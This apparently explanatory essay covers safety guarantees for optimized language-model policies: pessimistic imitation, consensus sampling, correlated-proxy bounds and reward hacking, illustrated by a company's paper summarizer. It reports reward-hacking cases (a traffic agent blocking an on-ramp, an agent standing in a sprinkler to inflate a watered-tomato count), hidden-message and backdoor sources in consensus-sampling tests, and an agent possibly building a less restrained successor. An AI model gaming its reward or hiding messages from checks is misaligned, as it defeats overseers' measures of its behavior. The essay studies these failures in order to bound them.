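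OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and rated the base model's teaching better in 84.7% of comparisons with the 10-nat policies and 88.7% of comparisons with the 20-nat policies. It also rated the 10-nat policies better than the 20-nat ones 82.3% of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo is a weak judge by current standards, but a teacher's silence is easy to detect.

If a policy nearly always follows a pattern and diverges from its reference by 10 nats, the reference must produce that pattern in at least about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence, so they infer that the policy was further from human behaviour than from the reference model. They did not check this against the training data.

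The experiment confirms only part of the theory. It shows that an optimizer can push an imitator into a simple pattern with little penalty and then keep it there, but not that the best-scoring strategies are generally simple, because silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its score.

### An imitator that asks for help

The repair that Cohen and colleagues propose comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). Their *pessimistic imitator* gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the people gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person what to do.

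For example, suppose three models of the company's scientists fit the demonstrations and disagree about how they would describe a new kind of study:

| Model of the scientists | Weight | Causal wording | Hedged wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0% | 100% |
| Second | 0.3 | 5% | 95% |
| Third | 0.2 | 20% | 80% |
| Weighted average | | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| Minimum | | 0% | 80% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator uses the average, and best-of-16 could raise its rate of causal wording from 5.5% to 60%. The pessimistic imitator never chooses causal wording on its own. It writes the hedged version 80% of the time and asks a scientist the other 20%.

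The imitator ranks its models of the people by weight and treats a model as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If the true model starts with weight w, and α is less than δw, the true model remains plausible forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

Whenever the true model is in the set, the imitator's probability for each output, written π_α, is no higher than the people's. The proof of the repair then takes one line:

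$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\alpha)=\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_\alpha(y)}\;\ge\;\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_H(y)}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_H)$$

Any policy within a KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the people. If people never do something, no policy at a finite KL divergence from the imitator will do it either. A cap on the density ratio also carries over, so the company could use the scientists' error rate as p₀ in bounds (a) and (b).

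It would still have to know that rate, because pessimism corrects the model's uncertainty about the people and has no effect on their mistakes.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate the imitator with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator had about half a million possible models of the agent, including the true one. Over 32,768 time steps, it asked the agent for help about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations. No client quit in any of the 20 runs. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that the chance of asking for help shrinks toward zero over time.

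This would be hard to apply to language models. Nobody can list all the plausible models of how people write, let alone calculate their weights. The proof holds only if the true model is on the list, and developers would have to guess its starting weight to set α. If they set α too high, they might exclude the true model. If they set it very low, the imitator has to satisfy many more models and asks for help more often.

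Long outputs make this worse. Suppose disagreement among the plausible models leaves 2% of the probability unassigned at each token. The imitator would then finish a 150-token summary without help only about 5% of the time. An optimizer could steer toward summaries on which the models agree, but only as far as its KL budget allows.

The obvious approximation is to train several models and take the minimum of their probabilities. Cohen and colleagues call this a possible step in the right direction, but are reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe could occur without a strong argument that the models cover every important possibility. Models trained on the same text could all be wrong about people in the same way. Staying close to human behavior would also limit how far the optimized policy could surpass people.

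### Work since 2024

The closest practical relative so far is an algorithm by Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. It uses k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities the models give it}}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities}}$$

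If the algorithm rejects an output, it tries again, and after R rejections it returns nothing. With s = 1 and R = 1, it returns each output with exactly the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, which is the pessimistic imitator's rule for a short list of models.

The chance of a bad output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. This holds for any definition of "bad", so nobody has to recognize the bad outputs. But the models' own rates still have to be low. If every model makes unsupported causal claims in 2% of summaries, the limit for R = 4 is 8%. Models often share mistakes, so the company can't count on some of them avoiding this one.

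Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on three image sources. Two used the same model to produce ordinary images, and the third hid a made-up credit card number in each image. Over 30 prompts, the algorithm never returned an image with a hidden number. With R = 1 it returned nothing for 37% of prompts, and with R = 4 it always returned an image. The test was easy because the two safe sources had identical distributions and so overlapped completely.

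Separately developed language models may overlap very little, and the overlap can shrink exponentially with output length. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation and expect better results for short, tightly specified answers. The company might therefore use the method for a single field in each summary, such as whether the study assigned its participants at random, rather than for the whole text. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), describes a method that tracks failed attempts and excludes models identified as unsafe for a particular task.

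*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves that an agent can avoid catastrophe and still learn to earn high reward if it asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. The share of steps on which it asks falls toward zero. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use almost no imitation. Their agent maximizes reward most of the time. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that a reward of −L, a very large loss, is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore expects that trying anything new could gain it little and might lose it a great deal. When its expected reward falls below a fixed threshold, it hands control to a trusted mentor.

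The 2024 theorem showed that an optimizer can exploit simple events that have never happened before. In the new design, such events make the agent hand over control. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent's own optimization will never cause a simple event unless a mentor has caused it before. They also prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor almost all of the time.

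Like the Bayesian imitator, this agent is impossible to compute exactly. It avoids harmless novelties along with dangerous ones, and it might build a successor that lacks its restraint. Its safety guarantee protects only against events that the mentors never cause. If the company's scientists served as mentors and sometimes wrote unsupported causal claims, the guarantee would not stop the agent from writing them too.

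## Guaranteeing only that the result is no worse than the reference

The approaches so far are all meant to establish how good the reference is. The company could leave that unknown and promise only that its optimized summaries will be no worse on average than the reference's. This is a *relative guarantee*, as opposed to an *absolute* one such as "at most 1% of summaries mislead."

### A bound based on correlation

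Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proved a relative guarantee for a proxy reward that correlates with true value. Let r be that correlation, measured over the reference's outputs. Let G be the rise in mean proxy reward under the optimized policy, in standard deviations of the proxy under the reference. If r is positive and the optimized policy produces only outputs the reference could produce, then

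$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[V]-\mathbb{E}_{0}[V]}{\sigma_V}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\boxed{r}}\left(G-\sqrt{\left(1-\boxed{r}^{\,2}\right)\chi^2}\right)$$

Here σ_V is the standard deviation of true value under the reference. As before, a box marks each term that depends on the true value of the reference's outputs. The right side contains only the correlation, not the average true value.

The symbol χ² stands for the *chi-squared divergence*:

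$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]-1$$

χ² penalizes a large rise in a rare output much more heavily than KL divergence does, because it averages the density ratio itself. Raising a fault from 1% to 10% of outputs gives a KL divergence of 0.14 nats and a χ² of 0.8. Raising it from 0.01% to 10% gives a KL divergence of only 0.6 nats but a χ² of about 100.

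The proof starts by rescaling the proxy and true value so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference. The proxy minus r times true value then has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can move the mean of any quantity by at most the square root of the product of χ² and its variance under the reference. So the proxy's gain exceeds r times the gain in true value by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem.

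### Best-of-n under the theorem

Suppose the company's proxy reward is normally distributed, with the same mean and spread for every paper. The best of 16 draws then scores 1.77 standard deviations above average. Mroueh gives (n−1)²/(2n−1) as an upper bound on the χ² divergence of best-of-n, which is 7.26 for n = 16. The last column gives the correlation at which the guarantee changes sign:

| n | Proxy gain | χ², at most | Guarantee at r = 0.9 | Guarantee at r = 0.7 | Break-even correlation |
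|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | +0.35 | +0.22 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.29 | +0.59 | +0.31 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 7.26 | +0.66 | −0.23 | 0.755 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 49.3 | −0.61 | −3.58 | 0.93 |

With a correlation of 0.9, best-of-16 must raise mean true value by at least 0.66 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.7, the theorem allows mean true value to fall by up to 0.23 standard deviations. Best-of-100 could lower it even at 0.9, because the divergence grows much faster than the proxy's gain.

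True value can rise even when the guarantee is negative. If true value and the proxy are jointly normal with correlation r, best-of-16 raises true value by 1.77r standard deviations, or 1.24 when r is 0.7. In the worst case, true value rises with the proxy until the proxy score is about one standard deviation above average and then drops steeply, so that summaries scoring two standard deviations above average are about as bad as those scoring one below. The correlation is still 0.7 because few of the reference's summaries score that high, but best-of-16 picks mostly from those few.

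Two features of the company's problem weaken the guarantee. First, some papers are easier to summarize than others, and best-of-16 only chooses among summaries of the same paper. If half the variance in scores comes from differences between papers, the gain shrinks to 1.25 while the bound on χ² stays the same, and the guarantee at 0.9 falls from +0.66 to +0.08.

Second, the theorem is poorly suited to rare faults. Suppose true value is 1 for a sound summary and 0 for a misleading one, and 2% of summaries are misleading. A normally distributed proxy can't have a correlation above 0.35 with true value, even if it ranks every misleading summary at the bottom. At 0.35, the theorem only limits the share of misleading summaries to 33%, which is weaker than the 28% limit that follows from the reference's error rate alone.

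### Tests with a stipulated true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on five tasks, each with a proxy that an optimizer could exploit. In the traffic task, the policy controls some of the cars merging onto a highway, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. A policy that optimized this proxy without restraint stopped a car on the on-ramp forever so that highway traffic could speed past. The other proxies were a score dominated by the cost of insulin, a pandemic score that left out political costs, a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a count of tomatoes that looked watered, which the agent could inflate by standing in a sprinkler.

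The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better:

| Task | What served as true reward | Reference | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | Commute time, as a cost | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic rules | The pandemic score with political costs included | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
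| Insulin doses (thousands) | The patient's health risk, as a cost | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot replies | A reward model with 8 billion parameters | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato watering | Tomatoes actually watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The last two columns differ in what they measure as well as in the formula. A policy's *occupancy* is how often it reaches each situation and takes each action there. In the insulin task, a policy can give slightly less insulin than the reference at every step and still take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on each action barely reflects this, but a penalty on occupancy does. Most of the improvement on that task came from penalizing occupancy instead of individual actions, since a KL penalty on occupancy scored −48.9. The distinction disappears when a model gives one reply to each request, as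 the company's summarizer does, and in that setting χ² did only slightly better than KL.

All these results required a true reward that the researchers could calculate, which they also used to choose the strength of each penalty. For the chatbot, they didn't train a comparison policy directly on the "true" reward, because they found that enough optimization could exploit that reward model too.

### What the average does and doesn't affect

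Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, considered every possible true reward with a given correlation to the proxy and looked for the policy with the best worst case. For any one policy, the worst case is

$$\boxed{\mathbb{E}_0[V]}+\boxed{\sigma_V}\left(\boxed{r}\,G-\sqrt{1-\boxed{r}^{\,2}}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-G^2}\right)$$

The first term, the reference's average true value, is the same for every policy, and σ_V scales the differences between policies without changing their order. The company can therefore decide which policy is best without knowing either, but it needs both to say how good that policy is. Suppose an expert would grade summaries from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 5 under the reference. At a correlation of 0.9, the worst case for best-of-16 is about 3.5 points above the reference's average. The worst case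 is therefore about 93.5 if the reference averages 90, and about 43.5 if it averages 40.

In a related corollary, Laidlaw and colleagues show that the optimized policy's shortfall from the best possible policy is at most the reference's shortfall minus the guaranteed improvement. They also show that for every correlation between 0 and 1, there are problems in which some policy improves both the proxy and true value, yet the guaranteed improvement is never positive. In such a case, the company could not use the theorem to certify a real improvement.

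Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the correlation without true-reward labels. They object that the earlier experiments tuned the penalty on the true reward, which nobody could do in practice. They instead tried nine values of the correlation and kept the one whose policy had the best worst case. In the traffic task, that value was 0.3. The policies trained with 0.3 and 0.4 beat the reference on true reward, but the other seven were worse than the reference. A method designed to guard against the worst case can therefore still produce a policy worse than the reference when the correlation is set wrongly or the training only approximates the theory.

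### A bias that the proxy and the evaluator share

The company has plenty of grades from its labelers, so it could measure the correlation between the proxy and those grades. Suppose each summary has a true value T and a persuasiveness S, which vary independently under the reference, each with variance 1. The labelers can't tell the two apart and report T + S. The reward model predicts their grades with a random error of variance 0.2, so the proxy is T + S plus that error.

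The proxy's correlation with the labelers' grades is

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2\times 2.2}}\approx 0.95$$

and its correlation with true value is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2.2}}\approx 0.67$$

With the first figure, the company would announce that best-of-16 improves its summaries by at least 1.0 standard deviations. With the second, the theorem allows the summaries to get worse by 0.33. The announced figure correctly guarantees an improvement in the labelers' grades, but not in true value.

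A stronger bias makes the measured correlation look better:

| Variance of persuasiveness | Correlation with grades | Correlation with true value | Apparent guarantee | Real guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 | +0.73 | +0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.77 | +0.90 | +0.05 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.67 | +1.00 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.56 | +1.13 | −0.84 |

The reason is that persuasiveness adds to what the proxy and the grades have in common, while the random error stays the same size.

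Laidlaw and colleagues give a way to establish the correlation for a learned reward. If the reward's mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the variance of true value, the correlation is at least 1 − ε. When calculated from the labelers' grades, ε is 0.2/2, so the correlation appears to be at least 0.9. When calculated from true value, the error also includes persuasiveness and ε is 1.2, so the lower bound is negative and not useful. It's impossible to tell from the grades which calculation applies, for the same reason that it was impossible to distinguish the two worlds with identical labels.

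If all three quantities are normally distributed, best-of-16 still raises true value and persuasiveness by 1.19 standard deviations each. This pattern might not continue among the most persuasive summaries, where the reference produces few examples. A summary might become very persuasive by leaving out the study's weaknesses.

A small sample with true-reward labels would help a great deal here. Liu and colleagues suggest using one to estimate the correlation, then taking the lower end of the confidence interval. If the scientist who reads papers in full grades a random sample and the estimated correlation is 0.9, about 15 summaries are enough for 95% confidence that the real figure is above 0.755. If the estimate is 0.8, just over 200 are enough, compared with about 4,800 for the absolute certificate.

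Those numbers depend on the data being roughly normal, and rare disasters make it far from normal. Suppose the proxy tracks ordinary quality perfectly, with a standard deviation of 5 points, but misses a dosing error that occurs once in 10,000 summaries and lowers the true score by 10,000 points. The real correlation is about 0.05. A sample of 1,000 summaries would probably contain no such error, and the scientist would measure a correlation of 1.

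### When "no worse" is enough

A relative guarantee suits a company that has already released the reference and whose readers accept the results. The company only has to decide whether to replace the reference with a new system, and if the new system is no worse on average, switching does no additional harm on average. Readers may accept the old summaries only because nobody has noticed that 4% of them are misleading, but refusing the upgrade wouldn't fix those summaries.

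The guarantee covers only the papers and the standard of value used to measure the correlation. If the company starts summarizing clinical trials for doctors instead of papers for curious readers, neither the correlation nor the readers' past acceptance carries over. Ten times as many readers could also mean ten times as much harm at the same error rate.

Because the guarantee concerns an average, a new policy can meet it and still be worse in some respects. For example, a policy could gain 1 point per summary through better wording while dosing errors rise from 1 to 1.5 in 10,000. The extra errors lower the average score by half a point, so the policy still scores half a point higher overall, even though it makes 50% more dosing errors.

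The company would also have to measure the correlation again for each new release. Selection removes most of the variation that the proxy can detect, so the variation it misses makes up a larger share of what remains. With normal distributions, a correlation of 0.9 under the reference falls to about 0.75 under the best-of-16 policy. If that policy became the next reference, a guarantee based on 0.9 would be too optimistic.

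A relative guarantee isn't enough for a first release, or for a regulator who demands a fixed error rate. Cutting misleading summaries from 40% to 35% satisfies "no worse", but 35% is still unacceptable. Conversely, if one in 10,000 of the reference's summaries is misleading, best-of-16 could produce nearly sixteen times as many and still be well under a 1% limit.

### Competing with the safest models in a group

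The result can also be compared with several models instead of a single reference. Given k models, the consensus sampling algorithm of Kalai and colleagues limits the chance of a bad output to R times the average chance for the safest s of them, where R is the number of attempts.

This is a relative guarantee, and it holds whether or not any of the models are safe. To get an absolute one, the company has to assume that at least s of them have a low enough error rate. Kalai and colleagues say this assumption is "neither trivial nor inherently justified".

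The claim that at least two of three models are safe may still be easier to defend than a claim about one particular model. Suppose each model has a 10% chance of being unsafe. If those chances are independent, at least two of the three are safe with probability 97%. If the models always fail together, the probability is 90%, the same as for one model. Language models do share many errors. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behavior) than against jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training), because an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in several models, whereas one jailbreak often works on many. A habit of turning correlations into causes is more like a jailbreak, because several models can learn it from similar text.

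The models must also overlap, or the algorithm will abstain. The overlap of a set of models is

$$\Delta=\sum_y \min_i \pi_i(y)$$

which is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they have no outputs in common. If more than half of the models are safe and the safe ones overlap by Δ, the algorithm abstains with probability at most

$$\left(1-\frac{\Delta}{s}\right)^{R}$$

With three models, of which two are safe and overlap by 0.2, this is 0.9^R. Ten attempts reduce it to 35% and 44 reduce it to below 1%, but with 44 the bound on bad outputs is 44 times the safe models' average. Kalai and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this trade-off in the worst case. Without a safe majority, the bound on bad outputs still holds, but hostile models may be able to make the algorithm abstain every time.

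The trade-off is much easier for a short answer, such as whether a study assigned its participants at random. Suppose the two safe models answer "yes" with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. Their overlap is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. With four attempts, the chance of abstaining is then at most 9%, whatever the third model does.

An experiment with random 64-bit strings shows what the algorithm can't remove. Two sources were ordinary, and a third hid a secret message in each string. When the message was one bit long, the ordinary sources also produced it about half the time, so the algorithm did little to suppress it. When it was 16 bits long, they produced it by chance only about once in 65,000 strings, and the algorithm suppressed it strongly. Similarly, the algorithm would suppress an unsupported causal claim only if the safe models seldom made one.

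The company could use the consensus sampler as its reference and apply best-of-16 to its outputs. With four attempts per draw, the chance of a misleading summary is at most 16 × 4 = 64 times the safest models' average. A guarantee of at most 1% would require those models to average no more than one misleading summary in 6,400.
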